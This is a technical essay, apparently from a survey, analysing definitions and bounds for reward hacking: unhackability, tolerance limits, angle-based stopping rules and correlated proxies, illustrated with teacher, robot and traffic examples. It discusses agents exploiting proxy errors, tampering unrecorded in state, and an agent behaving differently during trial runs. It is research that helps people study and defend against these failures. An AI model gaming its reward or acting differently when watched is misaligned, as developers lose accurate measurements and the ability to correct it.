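A developer could make unhackability attainable by shrinking the policy set to two policies. They could also keep every policy but ignore small losses in true reward, or ignore pairs of policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders if training is unlikely to reach them. Each relaxation allows more proxies, and with them some Goodhart effects.

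### Finite policy sets

Theorem 1 applies only to policy sets with volume. On a finite set, such as the set of policies that never randomise, a proxy can leave something out and still be unhackable. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which makes eight policies. Its return is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans.

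| True reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy reward | Reversed pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | none |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | attic alone against bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | none |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | attic and bedroom against kitchen alone |

In the first row, any gain in proxy return adds at least 1 from the attic and bedroom, and skipping the kitchen loses at most 1. In the third row, the two least valuable rooms are together worth 2.5, which is more than the kitchen's 2. This no longer holds if the kitchen is worth 3. As a rule of thumb, a proxy can omit details as long as their combined value doesn't exceed the value of any single detail it keeps.

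By Theorem 2, every true reward has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it on almost any finite set of policies. Such a proxy can be found by gradually rotating the true reward's direction until it points the opposite way. Two policies must tie before their ranking can reverse, and because there are finitely many policies, there is a first moment when some pair becomes tied and no pair has yet reversed. The reward at that moment is the proxy. The rotation has to avoid directions in which all policies tie at once, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* points out that this is impossible if the policies' occupancies all lie on one line. The occupancies of two policies always lie on one line, so when the set contains only two policies, any two non-trivial rewards either rank them the same way or are hackable.

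The theorem establishes only that some such proxy exists, not that the developer has it. Adding one policy can also undo the guarantee. In the first row of the table, for example, the robot could toss a coin, cleaning the attic on heads and nothing on tails. This policy has a return of 0.5 under both rewards. Cleaning the kitchen has a true return of 1 and a proxy return of 0, so the two policies form a reversed pair.

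Whether there is a reversed pair here depends on which policies are in the set, not how many. The set containing "clean everything" and all mixtures of "clean the kitchen" and "clean nothing" is infinite but has no reversed pair. The set containing "clean the kitchen" and all mixtures of "clean everything" and "clean nothing" has many. For example, cleaning everything 10% of the time and nothing otherwise has a proxy return of 0.2 and a true return of 0.3, while cleaning the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1.

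Unhackability over a finite set of policies tolerates small fixed noise. If the smallest difference between unequal true returns is g, errors that shift each return by less than g/2 can't reverse any pair. But it also allows every extremal, causal or adversarial effect that depends on a policy outside the set, such as showing films or breaking into the register. It can miss the solution cards even when they are in the set, because the set may not include the slightly worse lessons needed for a reversed pair.

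The guarantee therefore suits someone choosing among ten saved versions of a model better than someone who continues training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proves its two-policy result for a trained policy that has stopped changing, under assumptions that include noiseless preferences. Its experiments don't meet all of those assumptions. In the insulin-dosing simulation, results eventually got worse when training on the repaired reward went on for longer than it had during the repair process. Longer training did no harm in the traffic and pandemic simulations.

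### Simplifications

Skalse and colleagues also define an asymmetric version of unhackability, called simplification. A proxy simplifies the true reward if it reverses no pair, keeps every tie, and turns at least one strict preference into a tie. The proxy in the third row of the table simplifies the true reward, because it only counts rooms while the true reward gives all eight combinations different values. The first row's proxy does not, because it rewards the attic but not the equally valuable kitchen.

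A simplification must preserve ties in the true reward, so it excludes proxies that respond to a change with no effect on the true reward. Lessons with and without solution cards produce equal understanding but different marks, so marks are not a simplification of understanding, even if they pass as unhackable on a finite list. The same requirement makes simplification fragile under fixed noise, because even a tiny error breaks a tie.

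Simplifications allow losses in true return that leave proxy return unchanged. If the robot's proxy counts rooms, the robot can switch from the kitchen to the attic and lose half its true return without lowering its proxy return. Maximising the proxy gives it no reason to switch, but an agent with a goal of its own might have one. In the cobra model, the agent maximises H + M, so its prior goal H determines its choice whenever two policies tie on M. This allows an adversarial effect that equivalent rewards would exclude.

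Theorem 3 states when a non-trivial simplification exists on a finite set. Let D be the number of independent directions in which the policies' occupancies differ, and let Z be the number of independent directions between policies with equal true returns. A non-trivial simplification exists exactly when

Z ≤ D − 2.

The existing ties fix Z directions. If only one direction remains free, the proxy can rescale the true reward or flip its sign, but it can't create a new tie without making all policies equal. If two or more remain free, the proxy can rotate until another pair of policies ties. A true reward that treats many different kinds of behaviour as equally good may therefore have no simplification.

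(The printed theorem counts independent occupancy vectors where it should count differences between them, which makes D too large by one. The paper's own two-state environment shows the problem. One reward there gives the four deterministic policies returns of 1, 1, 3 and 5. Their occupancies differ in two directions and the tie uses one, so any further tie makes all four equal. The printed count of three would wrongly predict a simplification.)

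### Ignoring small losses

Skalse and colleagues suggest, without developing the idea, that approximate unhackability could count a reversed pair only if the loss in true reward exceeds a tolerance ε. In the earlier example, the teacher's weeks of explaining, problems and films are worth 3, 2 and 0 in understanding. If they earn 3, 1 and 0 in marks, no reversed pair loses more than 10 in understanding. The worst case is a switch from problems all year, which yields 20 in understanding and 10 in marks, to a mixture of explaining and films that yields barely more than 10 of each. If the marks are 3, 2 and 4, switching from explaining all year to films all year loses all 30 in understanding.

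A tolerance of 10 or 20 separates a proxy that is safe to maximise from one that is disastrous. But 10 is a third of the most the teacher can achieve, and at a tolerance of 5 both proxies fail. The criterion also still includes pairs that training may never visit.

Small losses can't add up to more than ε, however, even over a hundred changes that each improve the proxy return, because the criterion also applies to the first and last policies as a pair. The weaker criterion does allow any effect that reduces the true return by a small enough total, whatever the cause. This includes slight fixed noise, and solution cards that add 4.9 to the proxy return and subtract 0.1 from the true return.

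*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* works out a related tolerance for errors in a model of how the environment responds. It counts a pair only if both the gain under one model and the loss under the other exceed ε. Carried over to rewards, this is weaker than a limit on true losses, because a tiny proxy gain never counts, however much true return it costs. An optimiser that accepts every improvement would still take it. For rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 1, the paper's bound becomes

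1/(1 − γ) ≤ 1 + 1/√δ,

where δ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of next states. An error of 1% allows an effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) of 11, so γ = 0.9 is safe by this standard. With γ = 0.99, the error would have to be about 0.01%.

### A uniform bound on the error

For rewards, a developer can guarantee a tolerance by limiting the proxy's error everywhere. Suppose R̃(s, a) and R(s, a) differ by at most d at every state-action pair. Every policy's occupancies add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), so

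|J̃(π) − J(π)| = |Σ (R̃(s, a) − R(s, a)) η(s, a)| ≤ d/(1 − γ).

Now take a reversed pair, with J̃(π) > J̃(π′) and J(π) < J(π′). Its true loss is

J(π′) − J(π) = [J(π′) − J̃(π′)] + [J̃(π′) − J̃(π)] + [J̃(π) − J(π)].

The first and last brackets are each at most d/(1 − γ), and the middle one is negative, so a reversed pair can lose at most 2d/(1 − γ). With d = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 2.

The loss can come as close to 2 as we like. Suppose one activity has a true reward of 0.02 and a proxy reward of 0.01, while another has a true reward just above 0 and a proxy reward just above 0.01. The second has the higher proxy reward, and repeating it forever instead of the first loses almost 0.02 × 100 = 2. How much that matters depends on the scale of the rewards. If they range from 0 to 1, returns range from 0 to 100, so the loss is at most 2% of that range. A larger γ raises the maximum loss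 and the range of returns in the same proportion.

The bound describes small fixed noise much better than the label "hackable" alone, because the possible loss shrinks with the noise. It also covers overestimates that leave the ranking intact. If a reward model inflates the teacher's rewards by 25%, the largest error is 0.75 a week. With γ = 0.9, the proxy return can then exceed the true return by at most 7.5, and a teacher who only explains reaches that maximum.

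The difficulty is that d has to hold at every state-action pair, including those nobody has observed. With marks of 3, 2 and 4, the films have an error of 4, so the bound allows a loss of 80, although the teacher can lose at most 30. An authority that had seen only explaining and problems would measure an error of zero. Assuming a small d amounts to assuming there is no extremal error.

A small average error is not enough either. Among a million independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, the largest error, d, is typically around 0.05. With γ = 0.99, the possible loss is about 10. If extreme errors are more common than under a normal distribution, d can be far larger.

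Solution cards also make d large, because they add marks without adding understanding. Whether the bound still holds when other people react depends on what they change. The derivation doesn't use the probabilities of moving between states, so the bound holds if publishers only change how classes progress. But if their new books change how many marks a week of explaining earns, R̃ has changed and d has to be established again.

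### Counting only what training visits

Skalse and colleagues also suggest probabilistic unhackability, which would weigh reversed pairs by how likely they are to come up in training. This requires a model of training, and the choice of model can determine whether a proxy counts as unhackable.

Suppose the teacher's policy has one adjustable number θ for each activity and chooses each activity with a probability p proportional to e to the power of θ. If exact gradient ascent on marks adjusts these numbers, understanding changes at a rate proportional to

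Σ p² × (understanding − average understanding) × (marks − average marks),

where the sum runs over the three activities and the averages are those of the current policy. With marks of 3, 1 and 0, explaining is above both averages and films are below both, so both terms are positive. The term for problems can be negative, but never by enough to outweigh explaining. At 10% explaining, 80% problems and 10% films, for instance, the three terms are 0.021, −0.006 and 0.021. Understanding therefore never falls during training, whatever mixture of the three the teacher starts from, even though the pair is hackable. With marks of 3, 2 and 4, the same procedure ends with nothing but films.

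Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse gradient training for language models that learn from automatic checks, such as tests of the code they write. They assume that the check accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. Let p now be the probability that the check accepts an answer, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The proxy return is p and the true return is p(1 − q). Acceptance never falls along the path they study, and the path contains a reversed pair exactly when, at some moment,

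p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p).

If acceptance rises from 50% to 60% while the share of accepted answers that are wrong doubles from 10% to 20%, accepted correct answers still increase from 45% to 48% of all answers. If acceptance then rises to 65% and the wrong share to 30%, accepted correct answers fall to 45.5%, which creates a reversed pair. In the paper's language-model experiment, the check's reward rose while correctness fell.

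A developer can't evaluate this condition from the training record alone. Moya and colleagues prove that the prompts, answers, verdicts and gradients would look the same whether or not some accepted answers were wrong, because correctness never affects them. The proof assumes that any accepted answer could be wrong, so a developer who knows what typical mistakes look like can judge the condition better. Without that knowledge, the developer needs independent checks of some answers. Moya and colleagues used such checks to reverse the decline in their experiment.

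A criterion of this kind lets back in any effect that is off the path training is expected to take. It allows extremal errors if training stops early enough to avoid them, and tampering if the agent is unlikely to discover it. The result no longer holds if the agent takes a different path, which can happen with a better optimiser or when the agent explores for reasons of its own.

The harm a proxy does can also depend on the starting policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes a bad output whose proxy reward is above the starting policy's average but below the best output's. If the starting policy produces the bad output more often than the best one, training may stall near the bad output. Progress is then slow even though the proxy ranks the two outputs correctly, so a search for pairs that the proxy ranks in the wrong order may miss the problem.

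### Judging one state at a time

Pointwise definitions compare the two rewards at single state-action pairs and ignore how each reward ranks policies. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) says that reward hacking occurs when the proxy reward at some state-action pair is far above the true one, but doesn't specify how far.

Marks of 3, 2 and 2.9 would involve hacking by that definition, because films earn 2.9 and teach nothing. But explaining earns the most, so a teacher who maximises marks never shows a film. The definition counts large overestimates as hacking even in states that maximising reward would not lead to.

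It also misses losses from rewarding good behaviour too little. With marks of 1, 2 and 0, no activity gets more marks than it is worth, but the teacher who maximises marks sets problems all year and achieves 20 instead of 30. The insulin simulation in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* has a similar fault. Its proxy penalises the cost of treatment, and the policy trained on it saves money at the expense of patients' health.

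Excluding overestimates is still useful. If R̃ never exceeds R by more than d, the calculation for the uniform bound gives

J(π) ≥ J̃(π) − d/(1 − γ).

A high proxy return then guarantees a fairly high true return, which rules out the extremal case of full marks and no understanding. The policy may still be far from the best available. d also has to be small relative to the horizon, since an overestimate of 0.05 a week adds up to 5 when γ = 0.99.

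Singha proposes a second measure, the average size of the error over the states and actions that a policy visits. This removes the objection about films, because a teacher who only explains never encounters the error on films. But the measure applies to one policy at a time, so a developer has to know which policy will result from training.

Singha's training method gives less weight to rewards when several value estimates or human annotators disagree. It reduced hacking incidents by up to 93.6% in tests with simulated annotators. The method assumes that large errors occur where disagreement is high. If every annotator and every estimate overrates last year's answers by the same amount, they don't disagree, so the method doesn't give those rewards less weight.

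## What does a bound on the angle between two rewards protect against?

A proxy that gives 3 marks for explaining, 1 for problems and 0 for films is harmless to maximise, while one that gives 3, 2 and 4 is disastrous, yet both count as hackable. Karwowski and colleagues replace this yes-or-no verdict with a distance, the angle between the proxy and the true reward. A developer who can put an upper bound on that angle can use the bound to decide when to stop training.

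### Measuring the angle

Every reward function is a direction in the space of occupancies, but part of it may not affect how policies rank. The teacher's occupancies always add up to 10, so giving one extra mark for every activity adds 10 to every proxy return and doesn't change the ranking. Karwowski and colleagues remove such parts by projecting each reward onto the directions in which occupancies can change. The projected angle is the angle between the two projected rewards.

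With a single state, projecting a reward means subtracting its average. Explaining, problems and films are worth 3, 2 and 0 in understanding, and these values become 4/3, 1/3 and −5/3. Marks of 3, 1 and 0 become 5/3, −1/3 and −4/3. Both projected rewards have length √(42/9), about 2.16, and their dot product is 39/9. The cosine is therefore 39/42, or 0.93, and the angle is 22°. For marks of 3, 2 and 4, the same calculation gives 131°.

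The angle is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way, so any other angle makes the pair hackable. *STARC* (2023) introduced a family of distances between rewards that includes the projected angle. These distances remove whatever doesn't affect the ranking of policies, rescale the rest of each reward to a standard size, and compare the results. Two rewards of length 1 at an angle θ are 2 sin(θ/2) apart, so a bound on the angle also bounds that distance.

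### Why the true return can rise and then fall

With three activities and one state, the possible occupancies form a triangle whose corners are the three ways of doing the same thing all year. Suppose the test favours practice, so that marks are 2 for explaining, 3 for problems and 0 for films. The angle is now 38°. A teacher who starts with equal shares and follows steepest ascent, always changing her occupancies in the direction that gains marks fastest, takes this route:

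| | Explaining | Problems | Films | Marks | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| No films left | 4 | 6 | 0 | 26 | 24 |
| End | 0 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 20 |

At first she mostly replaces films with problems, which raises both rewards. Once the films are gone, she has reached an edge of the triangle and can raise marks further only by replacing explaining with problems.

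Karwowski and colleagues give a general explanation of why the true return rises or falls. Inside the solid, steepest ascent runs parallel to the projected proxy, so the true return must rise if the angle between the rewards is below 90°. When the path meets a face, it turns to follow the proxy's projection onto that face, and the true return may start to fall. It can fall only if the angle between the rewards exceeds the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to the face (for the teacher, 38° against 19°). In a larger environment, the path meets one face after another. They prove that the proxy gain per unit of occupancy moved never increases from one stretch of the path to the next. They explain that a smaller gain makes a fall in the true return more likely, so the risk of a fall grows with more optimisation.

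The resulting curve looks like the one Gao and colleagues measured in language models, but the likeness may be superficial. A commenter on Karwowski and colleagues' forum post doubted that reinforcement learning on language models resembles direct ascent through a space of occupancies.

### How often it happens

Karwowski and colleagues measure a fall by rescaling returns so that the worst policy gets 0 and the best gets 1, then subtracting the final true return from the highest one reached. The teacher's drop is 0.80 − 0.67 = 0.13. (The preprint reverses the subtraction, which makes every drop zero or negative, and then counts the positive ones. The published version corrects the sign.) The drop is also positive for marks of 3, 2 and 4, where understanding falls from the start, so a drop need not follow a rise.

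The experiment covered gridworlds of up to 14 by 14 squares, a cliff walk where the agent may slip off, environments with random transitions and up to 512 states, and branching trees. In each environment, the researchers drew two rewards at random, one of them the true reward, and blended them in different proportions to make ten proxies. They trained policies on each proxy at increasing levels of optimisation, using two methods that differ in how they keep some randomness in the policy. Counting the two methods separately, 19.3% of the 30,400 data points showed a drop in true reward.

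That percentage is weak evidence about proxies that people design, since it depends on how the researchers sampled theirs. Their further tests on random environments are more informative about the angle. Drops grew with the angle, but the angle accounted for only about 8% of the variation in drop size. The number of states made no clear difference.

The relationship is this weak partly because the shape of the set of occupancies matters too, so a small angle alone doesn't make a proxy safe to maximise. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case where maximising a proxy at a small angle to the true reward is disastrous. A terminal goal carries a large reward M, and the proxy also gives M/20 to an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a step towards the terminal one. Each attempt at the terminal goal forces the agent to spend a very long time elsewhere. If it collects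 M once in a hundred steps, it averages M/100 per step, so it does better on the proxy by staying at the instrumental goal forever for M/20 per step.

### When to stop

Suppose a developer knows that the angle is at most θ, but not in which direction the true reward lies. Training takes a step that changes the occupancies by a vector v, at an angle φ to the projected proxy. The least favourable true reward leans a further θ away from v, so its angle to the step is φ + θ. The step lowers the true return under that reward if φ + θ exceeds 90°, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ. The proxy gain per unit of occupancy moved is the length of the projected proxy times cos φ. This gives Theorem 1, which holds for any two policies π and π′. Some true reward within the angle θ prefers π to π′ exactly when

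(J̃(π′) − J̃(π)) / |η′ − η| < sin θ × |projected R̃|,

where η and η′ are the occupancies of π and π′. The length of the projected proxy is also the steepest slope that any step can have. At 30°, where the sine is ½, a step is thus safe for every candidate true reward only if it climbs at least half as steeply as the steepest possible step.

(The printed theorem allows angles up to 180°, but it holds only up to 90°. At 150° the sine is ½ again, so a step straight along the proxy passes the test. A true reward at 150° to the proxy would nevertheless lose from that step.)

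With marks of 2, 3 and 0, the teacher's first stretch has the steepest possible slope. The slope along the edge is only 33% of that, and a bound of 38° requires 62%, so the rule stops her when the films run out, where understanding peaks at 24. With marks of 3, 1 and 0, the slope along the edge is 65% of the maximum. A bound of 22° requires only 37%, so she may continue until she does nothing but explain.

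If the slope never increases along the path, as under steepest ascent, stopping at the first unsafe step also gives the best worst-case true return of any policy on the path. If the slope can increase, the rule may stop at a poor policy, but it still prevents the true return from falling.

### What stopping costs

The rule prevented every drop in Karwowski and colleagues' experiment, but it also gave up true reward, from an average of 10% in the random environments to 44% on the cliff. Losses varied widely around these averages. The median loss in the random environments was only about 0.1%, while some runs elsewhere lost everything. Among the runs that would have had a drop, the fitted trend suggests that stopping early was worthwhile only if the drop exceeded about a fifth of the full range.

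These losses arise because the rule guards against the worst true reward within the angle. When it stops a run, nearly all the others would usually have kept rising. If the authority can only bound the angle at 45° for marks of 3, 1 and 0, it has to stop the teacher at an understanding of 27.5, although continuing to 30 would have done no harm. A commenter on the forum post predicted that the rule would stop too early to be useful, because early progress on almost any proxy also improves some reward that later falls. Another replied that the bound excludes strongly opposed rewards. The experiment's figures partly support both, depending on the environment.

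The paper's pseudocode has the inequality reversed, so that training continues while the slope is at most the threshold. The mistake is probably only in the printed version. With the theorem's threshold, the printed loop would normally end before its first step, because the slope is steepest there. Code that never left the starting policy would also show no drops, but it could hardly have had a median loss of 0.1%.

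Karwowski and colleagues also describe a method that doesn't follow a path and instead searches all policies for the one with the best worst-case return. In practice, this means maximising the proxy minus a penalty on the part of the occupancies perpendicular to the proxy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also trains against a worst-case reward. Because exact occupancies are impractical to compute in large environments, it estimates them by training a classifier to compare the current policy's behaviour with a reference policy's.

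### Proxies that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, use a model without policies or time steps and also find that a proxy can help at first and do harm later. In the model, a person wants more of each of L attributes of the world. The attributes all draw on shared resources, and each has a minimum value. A robot maximises a proxy that depends on fewer than L of them.

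If the robot's optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could lower one a little further and spend the freed resources on something the proxy includes. That minimum may be tolerable. But utility is certain to end below any given level if two conditions hold. First, for every level of utility, the feasible states with at least that much utility must form a closed and bounded set, so that going far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. This tends to hold when attributes give diminishing returns relative to the resources they use. Second, some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

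Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a recommendation system with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is their sum, the sum of their squares can't exceed 100, and the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. If the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7 and none can fall below zero, utility starts at 16. Steepest ascent on the proxy raises utility to 20 at 5, 5, 5 and 5, then lowers it to 14.1 by the time it ends at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0.

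Theorem 1 applies here too, because it depends only on the geometry of linear functions. The true direction weights all four attributes equally and the proxy weights only two of them equally, so the angle is 45°. With that bound, the stopping rule halts the system exactly at 5, 5, 5 and 5. But to set the bound, the designers would need to know how much the attributes they left out are worth.

Both papers also suggest correcting the proxy along the way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough, a person can secure steady gains by repeatedly telling it which attributes matter most at that moment. If the robot also keeps the omitted attributes constant, the person can reach the optimum. Karwowski and colleagues sketch a version in which training pauses at an unsafe step to get a better proxy and a tighter bound from a more expensive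 source. If the proxies and bounds keep improving, training ends at the policy that is best for the true reward.

### Is a fall at a boundary an extremal effect?

A graph of the teacher's understanding against her marks looks like Manheim and Garrabrant's change of regime, with the boundary at 26 marks, so on this reading the fall in understanding past the boundary is extremal. Up to 26 marks, understanding rises by 0.79 with each extra mark, and beyond that it falls by 1 with each. An authority that fitted a line to the early data would predict understanding of about 27 at full marks, but the actual figure is 20.

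But neither reward has changed. A week of problems earns 3 marks and is worth 2 in understanding throughout the year, and even at the start, replacing explaining with problems would have raised marks and lowered understanding. Training made that swap only after it ran out of better ones. Anyone with both reward tables and a description of the environment could have predicted the fall before training began. In the textbook cases of extremal failure, by contrast, the surprise is that the measure itself turns out to be wrong under unfamiliar conditions.

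Whether the fall in true return is extremal depends on what counts as a "state" in Manheim and Garrabrant's definition. The closest match is a whole policy, in which case the metric and goal are the two returns, and their relationship changes at the boundary. If a state is instead a single state-action pair, the relationship between metric and goal stays the same. The fall therefore seems extremal in the returns but not in the rewards. The stopping rule prevents it if the bound on the angle is correct.

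### Errors in unfamiliar territory

In the comments on the forum post, John Wentworth objected that the bound assumes away the central problem. He argued that a proxy that is approximately right everywhere is approximately safe to maximise, but that the proxies in the standard examples stop being even roughly right once behaviour changes. In the cobra story, the bounty is a reasonable measure until people start farming snakes. One of the paper's authors replied that the angle gives all states and actions the same weight, however rarely they occur. Two rewards can therefore seem close under present behaviour and still be far apart by this measure, so a correct bound would already account for the snake farms.

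A larger version of the teacher's problem shows why the bound has to be correct. She now has 10,000 activities, half worth 1 in understanding and half worth −1. Each activity earns the same in marks as in understanding, except for one harmful activity that earns 5 in marks. The angle between the two rewards is only 3.4°, yet a teacher who maximises marks spends the whole year on that one activity and gets a true return of −10, when she could have had 10.

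The stopping rule works very well here if the authority uses the correct angle. Steepest ascent first drops the other harmful activities, which brings the true return to about 9.99. The next stretch gains 4 marks per unit of occupancy moved, less than the 6 the rule requires, so training stops. If the authority instead believes the angle is at most 2°, the rule requires only 3.5, and the teacher continues until the true return falls to −10.

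Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of training data or from expert judgements of the true reward. An expert who judged 1,000 of these activities at random would have a 90% chance of missing the one that matters and would then report an angle of zero. So a valid bound rules out losses from extremal errors along the training path, but finding one requires knowledge of the regions where those errors occur. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that if the bound is too small, the rule can do as badly as unrestricted training.

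### Noise as an angle

Regressional effects are easier to fit in. Let R̃ = R + Z, with independent errors Z that stay fixed throughout training, and let s be the length of the projected errors divided by the length of the projected true reward. In a space with many directions, random errors are almost perpendicular to any given reward, so R·Z is close to zero and

cos θ ≈ |R|² / (|R| × |R| √(1 + s²)) = 1/√(1 + s²),

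where all lengths and products refer to the projected rewards. Equivalently, tan θ ≈ s. Errors a tenth the size of the true reward give an angle of about 6°, half the size gives 27°, and equal size gives 45°. (The approximation is no use for the teacher's three activities, where there are only two directions and the errors may point anywhere.) *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) assumes the right angle outright in its model of best-of-n sampling, where the proxy is the true reward plus an error perpendicular to it.

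Slight noise means a small angle, so the stopping rule allows more optimization. If the bound on the angle is correct, the rule prevents every fall in true reward that fixed noise could cause. But the rule is designed for the worst possible arrangement of errors, which is rare when errors are independent, so it will often stop optimization too soon.

Like unhackability, a bound on the angle does not protect against two other forms of the regressional effect. A reward model that inflates every reward by 25% has an angle of zero to the true reward, so it meets any bound. The criterion also cannot represent noise that the environment redraws at every visit.

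### Interference and other agents

The angle treats causal effects much as unhackability does. Solution cards add to the angle like any other error, and if the bound is valid, the rule stops training before a step that would raise marks but reduce understanding. The harmless reading programme doesn't count as a failure. Tampering that the state doesn't record leaves the angle at zero, so the rule never stops training, even as the teacher learns to break into the register.

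As with unhackability, a trained agent's aims don't affect the guarantee, but they may affect the measurements it relies on. The rule needs the policy's occupancies, which developers would normally estimate from trial runs. If the agent behaved differently in trials, those estimates would be wrong.

The criterion also cannot represent how anyone else responds to the choice of proxy. The angle depends on the environment, because the projection uses the probabilities of moving between states. If publishers release new books that change how classes progress, the angle can change even though both rewards stay the same. The authority could then measure the angle again, but the new bound would hold only until the publishers responded again.

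## Does agreement with the true reward on ordinary behaviour protect against extreme behaviour?

To put a valid bound on the angle between two rewards, a developer has to know something about the true reward in situations nobody has observed. Developers have usually seen only that the proxy and the true reward are correlated when people, or an existing system, behave normally. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) base their definition of reward hacking on this correlation and work out how much protection it gives when a policy starts to behave differently.

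### Correlation under a base policy

One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share a highway with human drivers. The aim is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. The proxy is sensible when people drive as usual, because faster traffic then means shorter commutes. But a car trained to maximise average speed stops on the on-ramp and blocks everyone behind it. Average speed rises because the cars on the highway never have to slow down for merging traffic, even though the blocked drivers never finish their commutes.

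Laidlaw and colleagues call the ordinary behaviour the base policy. They scale occupancies to add up to 1, so that each one is the share of discounted time that a policy spends at a state-action pair. Under Definition 4.1, R̃ is an r-correlated proxy if its correlation with R is r, for some r above zero, when the base policy's shares determine how much each pair counts. Under Definition 4.2, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true return than the base policy:

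J(π) < J(base).

(They call a proxy "hackable" if some policy that is optimal for it does this. Below, the word keeps the meaning that Skalse and colleagues gave it.)

The first definition excludes proxies that never made sense. A proxy that flips the sign of the true reward has a correlation of −1 with it, so maximising that proxy is not hacking by this definition, although the pair is hackable. The second definition sets a threshold because, Laidlaw and colleagues argue, mediocre results are not necessarily hacking. They consider the base policy a natural threshold, since a designer whose trained policy does worse could have kept the base policy.

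Suppose that teachers normally spend 49.5% of their time explaining, 49.5% on open-ended problems and 1% on films. These activities are worth 3, 2 and 0 in understanding, and the test awards them 3, 2 and 4 marks. Under this base policy, the correlation between marks and understanding is 0.73, and the true return is 24.75 with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. Maximising marks means showing only films, which lowers the true return to 0. If the test instead awarded 3, 1 and 0 marks, maximising them would mean only explaining, which would raise the true return to 30. Definition 4.2 counts only the first case as hacking, and applying it doesn't require choosing a tolerance.

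### What the correlation guarantees

Let Δ̃ be a policy's gain in proxy return over the base policy, and Δ its gain in true return, each in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Write β(s, a) for the base policy's share of time at a pair and μ(s, a) for the new policy's share. The chi-squared divergence between them is

χ² = Σ (μ(s, a) − β(s, a))² / β(s, a).

It is zero if the shares are the same, and it grows fast when the new policy spends a lot of time where the base policy spends little. Theorem 5.1 then gives a lower bound on the true gain of any policy that visits only pairs the base policy also visits:

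Δ ≥ (Δ̃ − √(1 − r²) × √χ²) / r.

The proof takes three steps.

1. Shift and scale both rewards so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, and call the results Z and Z̃. The difference D = Z̃ − rZ has mean 0 there, and its variance is 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r².
2. Under the new policy, D has mean Δ̃ − rΔ. Since its mean under the base policy is zero, this equals Σ (μ − β) D, which is the same as Σ [√β × D] × [(μ − β)/√β].
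3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most the root of the summed squares of the first bracket times the root of the summed squares of the second. The first root is √(1 − r²) and the second is √χ². Rearranging Δ̃ − rΔ ≤ √(1 − r²) × √χ² gives the theorem.

If the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r = 0.8, then √(1 − r²) = 0.6. Suppose a policy gains 1.8 standard deviations on the proxy. If its divergence from the base policy is 4, the true gain is at least (1.8 − 0.6 × 2)/0.8 = 0.75, so the policy is guaranteed to improve on the true reward. If the divergence is 16, the lower bound falls to (1.8 − 0.6 × 4)/0.8 = −0.75, which allows a substantial loss of true reward despite the same proxy gain.

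A developer can't maximise the true return directly but can maximise the bound, which amounts to maximising

J̃(π) − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy and J̃ uses the scaled occupancies. For the teacher with marks of 3, 2 and 4, the best policy by this standard explains about 95% of the time and shows films for the other 5%. Her true return rises from 24.75 to about 28.6. She still shows more films than before, because a correlation doesn't reveal which activity the marks overrate. But films quickly become expensive. Showing nothing else means a divergence of 99.

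### The same rule as the angle, with different weights

A correlation is the cosine of an angle. A correlation of 0.8 corresponds to 37°, and √(1 − r²) is the sine of that angle. The theorem guarantees a true gain exactly when

Δ̃ / √χ² > √(1 − r²).

The left side is the proxy gain divided by the distance moved, as in Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule, so the two results are nearly the same but use different geometries. Laidlaw and colleagues weight each state-action pair by how often the base policy visits it, and they measure distance from the base policy rather than from the previous step.

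The weighting makes r much easier to estimate, because a sample of ordinary behaviour with the true reward judged for each item is enough. Overlooking the one over-rewarded activity among 10,000 ruined the estimate of the angle. If the base policy hardly ever does that activity, overlooking it barely affects the estimate of r, and doing it often still incurs a large chi-squared penalty. But r contains almost no information about rare behaviour, so all the protection there has to come from keeping the policy close to the base.

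### Low error on the training data

Definition 4.1 also covers learned rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a reward model's mean squared error is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, both measured under the base policy, then its correlation r with the true reward is at least 1 − ε. A model that fits its training data well is therefore a well-correlated proxy.

A reward model can closely fit the true reward on ordinary behaviour and still be unsafe to maximise. Suppose the base teacher shows films only 0.01% of the time. The marks are wrong by 4 on films and correct otherwise, so the mean squared error is 16 × 0.0001 = 0.0016, less than 1% of the variance in understanding. The correlation between marks and understanding is above 0.99, yet a teacher who maximises marks still gets a true return of 0. For any error limit above zero that the authority sets, films can be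 rare enough for the reward model to pass.

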